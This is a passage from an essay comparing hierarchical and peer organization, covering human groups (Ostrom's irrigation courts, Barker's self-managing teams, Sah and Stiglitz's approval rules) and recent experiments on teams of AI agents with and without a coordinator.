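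These methods work when a few dozen people all know each other and can move away from someone they dislike. They require constant vigilance, and at worst they are violent. Because Boehm chose societies that were already egalitarian, his survey is better evidence of how groups restrain leaders than of how often they succeed. Freeman set a lower limit for informal groups with a job to do, about five people, or ten to fifteen if they split into overlapping subgroups. She added that several members had to be able to do each task, so that nobody became indispensable.

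Larger groups have tried taking turns or drawing lots. Michels reports that many early English trade unions chose their delegates this way but stopped when the work came to require oratory and expert knowledge. Freeman saw the same difficulty with rotation, since people who give up a task too soon never learn to do it well. She also thought that people who keep a task too long start to treat it as their property.

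Ancient Athens used lots on a far larger scale. It had perhaps 30,000 citizens, all of them men, who drew lots for seats on a council of 500 that prepared business for the assembly. A councillor served for a year and could serve only twice in his life. But the Athenians elected their generals. Pericles had enormous influence and was re-elected for about fifteen years in a row, but the Athenians could still remove him. In 430 BC they dismissed and fined him, then soon elected him again.

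Fixed terms partly address the inertia on Cardano. Members who do nothing keep an incumbent in place if a delegation lasts until somebody cancels it, but an incumbent whose term ends has to win again. Two of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied elect seven-member councils for six-month terms. The outgoing councillors still control the shared account and have to sign it over to their successors, so members depend on the outgoing councillors' good faith. In some other DAOs, a program makes the transfer automatically. But a fixed term does little good if nobody else stands for the job, as happened in Debian's latest election.

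*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. The union had roughly 100,000 members and two established parties that competed for its offices, and sitting presidents repeatedly lost elections. This is the situation Freeman considered healthiest, in which rival networks compete for formal power and the other members choose between them.

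In their explanation, Lipset, Trow and Coleman answer Michels almost point by point. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with each other, in clubs and sports leagues that the union's leaders didn't run. There they learned how to manage an organization and heard news that hadn't come from the leadership. Officials earned little more than skilled printers did, so a defeated president could bear to go back to the trade. The drawback was constant campaigning, which takes time and can divide a union when its members need to face an employer together.

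One such union refutes an iron law but not a tendency, and the three sociologists chose the printers because their union was so unusual. Other unions could copy its elections and term limits more easily than its large supply of members capable of taking over. The early leagues of Italian farm workers tried to create such a supply. According to Michels, they opened their accounts to every member partly so that anyone could learn bookkeeping and be ready to lead, but he thought this could work only on a very small scale. The printers managed something similar in a union of 100,000, largely through clubs they had joined to socialize.

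## Do peers hold each other to account and catch mistakes?

The American printers could vote out a union president, but an election every few years does nothing about a colleague who skips a shift or botches a job. In a peer arrangement, the other members have to confront that colleague themselves. Williamson expected a supervisor to do this better. A standard economic argument for his view is that whoever confronts a shirker bears all the unpleasantness and gets only a small share of the benefit, so everyone waits for somebody else to do it.

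The best evidence that peers can overcome this problem comes from people who share a canal, a forest or a fishery. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades comparing such groups and won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work.

### How farmers police a canal

Ostrom wanted to know why some groups had managed a shared resource for centuries while others had ruined theirs. She first looked for specific rules that the successful groups had in common and couldn't find any. The similarities turned out to be more general. She called them "design principles", and her chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) explains all eight:

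1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. What members take out is in proportion to what they put in, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by a rule can help to change it.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so a first or minor offence brings a light penalty and later or worse ones bring heavier penalties.
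6. Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small self-governing units are nested inside larger ones.

The irrigated farmland around Valencia, Spain, has most of these features. Ostrom (1990) recounts in *Governing the Commons* that 84 farmers met at a monastery in 1435 to write down the rules for two canals, and that many of the rules were already old. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the *syndic*, every two or three years. He must farm land on the same canal, and he employs ditch-riders to patrol it.

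When water is low, as it usually is, farmers take turns from the head of the canal to its tail. Each takes as much as his crops need, and anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. So the next farmer in line is usually standing near his gate, where he can watch his neighbour with almost no effort. He also has the most to lose if the neighbour cheats.

Accusations go to a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, without lawyers and in front of onlookers. The syndics of seven canals are the judges, but a syndic sits out any case involving their own canal. Afterwards the syndics can hold a second meeting to agree on how to handle shortages. In this nested arrangement, each canal runs its own affairs, and the syndics meet jointly only about matters that one canal can't settle alone.

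In Castellón, which had a very similar system, the town's books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Roughly 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so recorded thefts came to 0.8 percent of those chances. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true figure would still be only about 3 percent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the water came round every two weeks, and because a farmer whose crops were already wet had no reason to steal.

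The fines were tiny, usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. This puzzled Ostrom, who had studied policing and knew the usual theory that a penalty deters people only if it outweighs what they expect to gain. She argued that most people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe others are following it too. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. A harsh fine for a farmer who stole water once, in a desperate week, would mostly have made him resentful.

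Light penalties also allow for the possibility that the rule is wrong. In one Japanese village that Ostrom describes, a guard on shared mountain land caught thirty people cutting poles before the official date, including the heads of leading households. They believed the village headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. The village still fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school.

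The political scientist Michael Cox coded 33 studies for Ostrom's chapter. Of these, 24 gave her principles moderate or strong support and one strongly contradicted them. He and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies, and about two-thirds supported the principles. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work concludes that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders do. Consistent with this, a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that local people with a recognized right to harvest were more likely to monitor each other, and that forests were in better condition where they did. But people may also be more willing to guard a forest that is already in good condition.

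These groups still have officials. A syndic can fine farmers and, in a severe drought, decide how long each of them may have water. But the farmers elect him, and he can lose his job if he treats them unfairly. The groups also depend on the state, at least to leave them alone. Ostrom notes in Ingram and Hong that if a government doesn't recognize the users' rules, anyone who loses a vote can ask officials to overturn the result, so the group can change its rules only when everybody agrees.

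It is also easy to catch people breaking the rules on an irrigation canal, because the same families farm next to each other for generations and can see an open gate from the next field. A careless paragraph in a colleague's safety report is much harder to spot.

### When colleagues are stricter than a boss

Peers can also be too hard on each other. James Barker, a communication researcher, studied a small American maker of circuit boards after it replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988. His 1993 paper, *Tightening the Iron Cage*, follows the teams for several years.

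At first, team members discussed what mattered to them, such as shipping orders on time, and stayed late when necessary because they had agreed it was important. As the company grew, it hired many temporary workers who hadn't been part of those discussions. The existing members expected these newcomers to live up to the team's shared values if they wanted a permanent job. Eventually the teams wrote these expectations down as rules with penalties. One team decided that anyone who came in late a third time and made no effort to improve would have to leave.

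One worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat with his neighbours when the supervisor was away, but now the whole team was watching him. Barker concluded that the teams controlled their members more powerfully than the supervisors had. Their control was also harder to resist, because the workers had helped make the rules and couldn't resent them as a supervisor's idea.

A likely reason the irrigators charged pennies while the circuit-board workers threatened people's jobs is that the irrigators had a court. In Valencia, the judges came from other canals, and the penalties followed written rules. In Barker's company, the same few teammates made a rule, watched for violations and decided on the punishment, and a worker who thought the rule unfair had no particular person to complain about. The amount of monitoring can't explain the difference, because both groups watched each other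 closely.

Barker's account covers only one company, whose teams had to meet the deadlines of a business they didn't own. Some of the strictness may have come from that pressure rather than from peer control. But the account is a serious problem for the idea that removing bosses automatically makes people freer. It is also relevant to growth, because the teams' rules became formal when newcomers arrived.

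### How many approvals should a decision need?

Honest mistakes are harder to catch than cheating, because the person who makes one doesn't know about it and a colleague may miss it too. An organization can ask more people to check, but it then has to decide what to do when they disagree. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this problem in several papers, beginning with *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986).

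In their model, reviewers pass or reject proposals. They all want the same thing, but they sometimes reject good proposals and pass bad ones. Suppose each reviewer passes 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones.

If a proposal needs approval from two reviewers, a good one passes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and a bad one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. If approval from either reviewer is enough, a proposal fails only when both reject it. That happens to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of good proposals and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of bad ones, so 96 percent of good proposals and 51 percent of bad ones pass. Under majority rule with three reviewers, a good proposal passes if all three approve it (51.2 percent) or exactly two do (38.4 percent), for a total of about 90 percent. By the same calculation, a bad proposal passes about 22 percent of the time.

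The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. The table shows the total result for 100 proposals, half of them good, without subtracting anything for the reviews themselves.

| Rule | Good passed | Bad passed | Good earns $1,000, bad loses $1,000 | Good earns $1,000, bad loses $5,000 | Good earns $7,000, bad loses $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | $25,000 | −$35,000 | $265,000 |
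| Both of two | 64% | 9% | $27,500 | $9,500 | $219,500 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | $22,500 | −$79,500 | $310,500 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% | $34,000 | −$9,200 | $302,800 |

Majority rule does best when the loss from a bad proposal equals the gain from a good one. Requiring two reviewers to both approve does better once the loss is a little more than twice the gain, which is why hospitals often have two nurses check a dangerous drug. Requiring only one of the two to approve does best once the gain is about 4.6 times the loss. Publishing works roughly like this, because an author rejected by one publisher can try another, and a single bestseller can pay for several failures. Wikipedia goes further and requires only one person's approval to publish an edit, since other editors can revert it.

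The two-reviewer rules differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on what the disputed proposals are worth. In this example, the reviewers split over 16 of the 50 good proposals and 21 of the 50 bad ones. At equal stakes, accepting all 37 would lose $5,000, the difference between the two rules in the table.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also show that a committee should require more approvals when the proposals it receives are worse. If only ten of the hundred proposals were good, majority rule would lose about $10,500 at equal stakes, and requiring two approvals would lose $1,700. Requiring all three reviewers to approve would earn about $2,700.

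Reviews also cost money. In a chain of two, the second reviewer sees only what the first one passed, so 100 proposals need about 155 reviews. A committee of three in which everybody reads everything needs 300. At equal stakes, the committee earns $6,500 more than the chain, so the extra reviews are worth having only if each costs less than about $45. But a committee's members can all read at the same time instead of in turn.

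Sah and Stiglitz call the chain a "hierarchy" and the either-reviewer rule a "polyarchy", but their hierarchy doesn't need a boss. Two equals who can each veto a proposal will produce the same 64 and 9 percent. Peer groups and companies with managers can therefore use any of these rules. The model shows that a group needs to choose its approval rule to suit its errors, whether or not it has a boss. It doesn't show that hierarchies catch more mistakes than peers do.

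### Reviewers who know about each other

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewers judge independently, meaning that among proposals of the same quality, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. If the second reviewer copies the first, requiring two approvals lets through 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones, the same as requiring one. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the rates fall between these and the rates for independent reviewers.

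Reviewers who never talk may still adjust to each other. In an earlier version of their 1986 paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let reviewers choose how strict to be. Those in a chain became more lenient, because the first knew that someone would recheck the proposal and the second knew that someone already had. Suppose this leniency raised each reviewer's pass rate from 80 to 90 percent for good proposals and from 30 to 45 percent for bad ones. Requiring two approvals would then let through 20 percent of bad proposals instead of 9, so a second check would still help, but less than if reviewers stayed as strict.

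Under the either-reviewer rule, reviewers became stricter because nobody would recheck what they passed and some of the proposals they saw had already been rejected elsewhere. This can change which rule is better. When reviewers' standards are fixed, a worse set of proposals favours the chain. But in one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, where a good proposal gained as much as a bad one lost, reviewers who could adjust their standards did better under the either-reviewer rule when most proposals were bad.

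Groups can combine the rules. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions*, an essay on Sah and Stiglitz's work, discusses several chains of reviewers working side by side, as when many firms each have their own levels of approval. With the pass rates used above, two chains of two would let through 87 percent of good proposals and 17 percent of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts.

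Adding reviewers brings smaller and smaller gains, however. A majority vote of five reviewers passes 94 percent of good proposals and 16 percent of bad ones, only about five points better on each than a majority vote of three. Engineers have proved that they can build a completely reliable system out of unreliable parts, but Sah (1991) points out that this requires an infinite number of parts and so, in economic terms, an infinite cost.

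### Do teams do better with a leader?

Models can't show how real people behave when one of them is in charge. The broadest evidence on that comes from *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, in which Lindred Greer, de Jong and colleagues combined 54 earlier studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were less viable, meaning less able to keep working together (−0.11).

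These effects are small. With a correlation of −0.08, about 47.5 percent of the more hierarchical half of teams would perform above the median, compared with 52.5 percent of the less hierarchical half. Hierarchical teams were more prone to conflict, which statistically accounted for the link between hierarchy and worse performance. The link was stronger in teams whose membership kept changing, whose members had different skills, or whose ranks could easily shift, which gave members more to fight about.

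Greer and colleagues had also expected hierarchy to help on complex or interdependent tasks, as Williamson's theory would predict, but the data didn't support this. Hierarchy was more helpful only when the task was ambiguous. In *Hierarchy in Teams*, De Morree (2024) goes further and tells readers of Corporate Rebels, which he co-founded, that flatter teams will probably do better in most situations. A correlation of −0.08 is too weak to support such general advice. It also can't establish causation, since a team may get a stricter boss because it is struggling.

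The word "hierarchy" is ambiguous here too. *Different views of hierarchy and why they matter* (Bunderson, Van der Vegt and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between unequal influence and cascading influence. In a team with cascading influence, Ada influences Bo and Bo influences Cy, but Cy doesn't influence Ada, so it is always clear who defers to whom. Among the 75 teams studied, those with more unequal influence had more conflict and performed worse, while those with a clearer cascade had less conflict and performed better. Greer and colleagues could say very little about cascading influence. After they published a correction for putting one study in the wrong category, their collection had only one study of it.

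An experiment is better at separating cause from effect. The economist Florian Englmaier and colleagues observed about 280 teams, with more than 1,200 members in all, that had 60 minutes to solve a series of puzzles and get out of an escape room. The researchers asked some of the teams to choose a leader before they started. Of these teams, 63 percent got out in time, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Whether the researchers described the leader's job as coordinating or motivating the team made little difference. The teams with leaders also found solutions that were no less original. The gap grew mostly after about 45 minutes, when the teams without leaders may have been running out of ideas or patience.

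A difference of 19 percentage points is large, but teammates chose these leaders, who couldn't discipline or remove anybody. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a team in a hurry should agree on who will coordinate it, but much less evidence about whether that person needs the right to give orders. The request may also have helped just by making people stop and think about how to work together.

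Özgecan Koçak, Daniel Levinthal and Phanish Puranam ran a computer simulation of agents learning by trial and error which options were best. In some groups but not others, one agent influenced what the rest believed. No agent had the power to control what another did, and none was wiser than the rest. In Goizueta Business School's *Decoding Hierarchies in Business*, Koçak explains that the groups with an influential member found a good enough answer sooner, while agents who learned separately found the best answer in the long run.

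For example, suppose ten cooks are looking for the best bread recipe. If they all follow one cook's opinion, they will soon be baking the same decent loaf, and nobody will discover a better recipe whose first attempts turn out badly. Cooks who ignore each other will bake a lot of bad bread before they find a better recipe. Koçak gives scientific research as an example of work that suits independent search, although she adds that even research projects often have a lead who helps coordinate.

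These results differ partly because the tasks were different. In an escape room, the task is ambiguous at first, time is short, and anyone can see when a lock opens, so a leader's wrong guess wastes only a minute or two. Even Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy helped with this kind of work. A search for a new drug has no such deadline and benefits from people trying different things. Many of the teams in Greer and colleagues' studies had also worked together far longer than an hour, which gives people time to resent each other's rank.

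*A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership–Team Performance Relations* combined results from 3,198 teams and found that teams tended to perform better when several members led, though this may be because successful teams find it easier to share leadership.

Nearly all of this research is about small groups, whose members can settle most things by talking, so a boss saves them little effort. The finding that hierarchy doesn't help small teams with interdependent work is therefore no basis for predicting what would happen with a thousand people.

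### Why subordinates keep quiet

The people best placed to notice a boss's mistake are often those with the least power. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether hospital nurses would challenge a doctor. A stranger telephoned 22 nurses on duty, introduced himself as a doctor, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Twenty-one of the nurses were about to give it when an observer stopped them.

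In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the hospital had a chain of two reviewers, but the second passed nearly everything, so requiring the nurse's agreement added little protection.

The result may exaggerate how obedient nurses are. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. Knowledge of the drug and the chance to consult other nurses probably both helped, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

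Silence is common in offices too. The management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in 2003, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship. People can have the same fears about speaking up to peers. A member of one of Barker's teams who thought the lateness rule was cruel would have had to tell the people who wrote it, and then keep working with them.

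Hierarchy can speed a group up while discouraging its members from speaking up about problems. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky studied the records of 30,625 Himalayan climbers on 5,104 expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died. Solo climbers showed no such pattern, so the difference probably has to do with how groups behave. The researchers suggested that a clear order of command helps a team coordinate but makes junior climbers less willing to mention that the weather is turning or that someone looks ill. This remains a plausible guess, because they had no recordings of what people said on the mountain.

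Mistakes are also hard to count when people don't report them. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the best-run teams to have the fewest, but they had more on record. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were less afraid to report mistakes, so a unit with a frightening manager could look safer than it was. Studies that compare flat and hierarchical organizations by their recorded errors face the same problem.

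Organizations can teach junior members to speak up without abolishing rank. Airlines began training junior pilots to question their captains after a series of crashes in which crew members had noticed a problem but failed to press the point. In a survey published in 2000 by the psychologist Bryan Sexton and colleagues, 97 percent of pilots rejected the idea that senior people should be closed to input from juniors, compared with 55 percent of consultant surgeons. The pilots' answers suggest that they expect captains to listen to juniors even though captains still have the final say on a flight, but what people tell a survey may differ from what they do in an emergency.

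## Do AI agents work better under a coordinator or as peers?

To compare teams of AI agents with and without a coordinator, researchers can give the same models the same task many times and change only who talks to whom and who has the last word. Such a controlled comparison is rarely possible with human teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

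### Five ways to arrange the same agents

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents each attempt the task without communicating. A program then joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator coordinates the other agents, which communicate only with it.
- In a decentralized team, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
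- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents send each other some messages.

In the decentralized team, the agents work as peers. Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Each arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team could use less computing than an agent working alone. The table shows the share of tasks each arrangement completed on five of the benchmarks, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

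| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |

Using a coordinator instead of peers never changed the result by more than about five percentage points. Peers did slightly better on three of these benchmarks and coordinated teams on two. The task mattered far more, since both kinds of team easily beat a single agent at financial analysis but did much worse than one at planning. On the sixth benchmark, which consisted of command-line tasks, coordinated teams completed 27.8 percent and single agents 34.4 percent.

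The logs show why the tasks differed so much. In a question about a company merger, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effect on its operations. These parts hardly depend on each other, and an agent alone ran out of time to study them all in depth. The planning tasks came from Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks in a grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computation the team needed for reasoning.

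Kim and colleagues found that teams took far more turns than single agents but succeeded about as often. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and had an overall success rate of 46.6 percent, compared with 26 turns and 47.7 percent for peers, and 28 turns and 46.3 percent for coordinated teams. Turns rose faster than the number of agents, much as the number of pairs does in a human group. By their estimate, a team of ten would need about 157 turns, and with a fixed budget, agents in a team of more than three or four would have too little left for their own reasoning. This limit applies to agents that discuss their work at length, so much larger teams can avoid it if their members mostly work separately.

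In one side experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in coordinated teams and found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This goes against the usual assumption that the most capable member should lead.

Even the newest of these models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had been replaced several times by late 2026. The study's most robust finding was that teams stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the tasks by itself. If that threshold still holds, newer models will have made teams unnecessary for many of the tasks in the table, and teams will now be useful mainly for harder tasks. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models, but the reasons for the difference between finance and planning probably still apply.

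### An often-quoted error figure

In this study, errors multiplied by 4.4 with central coordination, 5.1 in hybrid teams, 7.8 among peers, and 17.2 among independent agents, which never communicate and whose answers nobody compares. People often cite the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 as evidence that agents need a central coordinator, but the 17.2 figure doesn't measure how agents perform as peers.

Kim and colleagues estimated these numbers from the agents' logs to measure how much extra work coordination failures had caused, not how many answers were wrong. Teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent agents, for example, failed on 63 percent of tasks overall, compared with 53 percent for single agents. After they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, Kim and colleagues found that the multiplication figure by itself didn't significantly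 predict success.

Teams with a coordinator were modestly better at catching certain mistakes. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1 percent of cases in coordinated teams and 11.5 percent in peer teams. They left out something they had already established in 8.3 percent of cases in coordinated teams and 11.2 percent in peer teams. Both kinds of team did better than single agents on these two measures. Hybrid teams had more coordination failures, such as two agents claiming the same job. These failures occurred in 12.4 percent of hybrid teams' cases, compared with 3.2 percent for peer teams and 1.8 percent for coordinated teams.

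### A manager who can send work back

The orchestrator in a centralized team has three advantages over the other agents: it divides the work, every message passes through it, and it can overrule them. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) came closer to testing authority alone.

Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using each laptop's specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. In one team, the manager could reject a colleague's work and demand a revision, up to twice per report. In the other, the manager passed the work along and could only comment.

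The teams whose managers had no authority wrote slightly better reports, according to a panel of five AI models, which found them clearer and rated their usefulness at 4.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.62 for the teams with a powerful manager. The teams with a powerful manager also processed 51.5 percent more text. Before any revision, their drafts were indistinguishable from the other teams' reports on measures such as variety of vocabulary. But their final reports had 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. Agachan and colleagues connect this to a known tendency of language models to give in when someone in authority criticizes them, for example by watering down a correct paragraph when told it is too bold.

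The difference in quality is small, and the judges were AI models too. The experiment also didn't completely isolate the effect of authority, because managers with the power to reject work read everything the team had written, while the others read only the latest contribution. Still, this is good evidence that giving a manager the power to demand changes can use a lot of resources without any benefit.

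Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it otherwise. Their results support only the claim about harm. The list of specifications was the only part of the reports that a program could check against the facts, and both kinds of team got nearly all of the specifications right, so a manager had little to improve.

### Twenty equal agents at Cursor

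Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, wanted many agents to work on one large program for weeks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes the company's first design, which gave all the agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent could see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

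The lock became a bottleneck. Agents kept it too long or forgot to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting. Cursor then let every agent read the file freely and rejected a change only if someone else had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable but exposed a deeper problem. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish.

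Cursor's next design divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker takes a task, finishes it and adds the result to the shared code without keeping track of the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. With this design, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week.

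The lock is weak evidence against peers, because any twenty workers who all have to write in one book will form a queue. The neglect of hard tasks is stronger evidence. People also avoid dull or unpleasant jobs, although the agents had no wages or free time to protect. But Lin describes a series of design changes, not a controlled experiment, and says that the agents' written instructions mattered more than the models or the software that ran them. Better instructions might have led equal agents to take on harder work.

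The new design also has less hierarchy than it appears to. Planners decide what needs doing, but no agent approves each worker's code. Cursor tried an "integrator" to control quality and resolve conflicts, then removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The workers could already resolve conflicts among themselves.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A project at Anthropic seems to point the other way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at the company, describes how 16 agents with no orchestrator wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

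The agents coordinated through Git, which tracks changes to shared code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name. If another agent had already added that file, Git rejected the duplicate and the second agent had to choose another task. Each task therefore had its own lock, which is probably why these agents, unlike Cursor's, didn't queue. They had no other way to message each other, and usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious.

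Nicholas Carlini, the researcher, did much of a manager's work. He spent most of his effort on the tests, which he says had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, he added an automatic check that blocked such changes. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster, criticizing its design and writing documentation.

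His most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then they had worked on hundreds of failing tests and then on small programs, so each agent could take a different one. The kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. They were no more useful than one agent.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it had narrowed the fault down. By halving the number of possible files each time, an agent could find a fault in one file out of a thousand in about ten attempts. Each agent could now look for different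 faults in different files.

This project shows that AI agents can build something large and complicated as peers, since no agent had authority over the others. But a person chose the goal, built the tests, assigned the special roles and divided the one task the agents couldn't divide themselves.

### What a verifier does for peers

Carlini's tests are an example of a *verifier*, a test or judge that can tell correct work from incorrect. A good verifier does several of a manager's jobs. Each agent could see what remained to be done from the list of failing tests, so nobody had to draw up tasks. If two agents preferred different fixes, they could test both and keep the one that passed. The verifier may also be why these agents didn't settle for small, safe changes, because a failing test keeps failing until somebody fixes the fault.

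Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, measured how much a team's performance depends on recognizing good work. They formed teams of three models from different developers and let them learn how to collaborate. After each practice problem, one member read what the team had written, looked for what had gone wrong and proposed a new strategy. Each strategy set out who took part in each stage of the discussion and in what role, but not how to solve the problem. One strategy used the model DeepSeek-V3 for unusual ideas but left it out when the others checked them, because it was inventive but often wrong. The team tested each strategy on other practice problems and kept up to ten of the best. For a new problem, it used all the strategies it had kept, and one member chose the final answer.

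On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7 percent correct, compared with 48.8 percent for its strongest member. The team did far more computing, so a fairer comparison is with a single model that played all the roles itself on roughly the same computing budget. That model got 58.7 percent.

The team also beat a perfect selector, which would get a problem right whenever at least one member had solved it alone. The selector would have scored 59.0 percent, so the discussions seem to have produced answers that no member had found separately. In one problem, all three models began with wrong answers. One had the right method but had miscounted, the second corrected the count, and the third checked the result. Some of the team's advantage over the selector may come from having up to ten attempts at each problem.

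A second team worked on questions of science, general knowledge and logic. It produced at least one correct answer for 87.9 percent of the questions but chose a correct one for only 72.8 percent, barely better than the 72.1 percent scored by a single model playing all the roles. The team sometimes failed to recognize its own correct answers because a wrong explanation of, say, a chemical reaction can look as convincing as a right one, whereas a reader can often check a step in a mathematical argument.

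To test this explanation, Pappu and colleagues showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and asked them to pick the right one. They then ranked eight benchmarks by how often the models chose correctly and by how much the team had outperformed its strongest member. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, and the mathematical ones may have suited the team for other reasons, but the result fits the two projects and the laptop reports. It also means that the lack of a verifier is not a reason to appoint a manager, since a manager who can't recognize good work is no better able to choose a solution than the peers are.

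### The boss or the division of work?

Both coding projects improved when someone divided the work better, but dividing work isn't the same as directing the agents who do it. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two by comparing ways of organizing the same five agents, using one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, throughout. At one extreme, a controller planned each task, chose agents to carry it out, reviewed their results and ordered them to redo poor work. At the other, whichever agent held a task decided whether to do it, split it or pass it to another agent.

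In 13 settings between these extremes, a coordinator split the task into parts and sent each part to either the controller or the peers, with a probability that varied by setting. An intermediate setting did best in five of six tests, and the fully decentralized extreme did best in the other. This seems to support a blend of hierarchy and equality, and Lin at Cursor likewise thought the right amount of structure was "somewhere in the middle".

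The detailed results suggest a different explanation. In two intermediate settings, the coordinator split the task into small parts. It sent nearly all of them to the controller in one setting and all of them to the peers in the other. Comparing these settings with the extremes separates the effect of splitting the task from the effect of the controller. The figures are average percentages of correct answers. Peng and colleagues ran one test, MMLU-Pro, twice, with agents whose earlier experience came from different material each time.

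| Test | Controller, task whole | Controller, task split | Peers, task split | Peers, task whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), experience from BBH | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 64.3 |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 55.4 |
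| SMFR (another reasoning test) | 24.3 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 4.2 |

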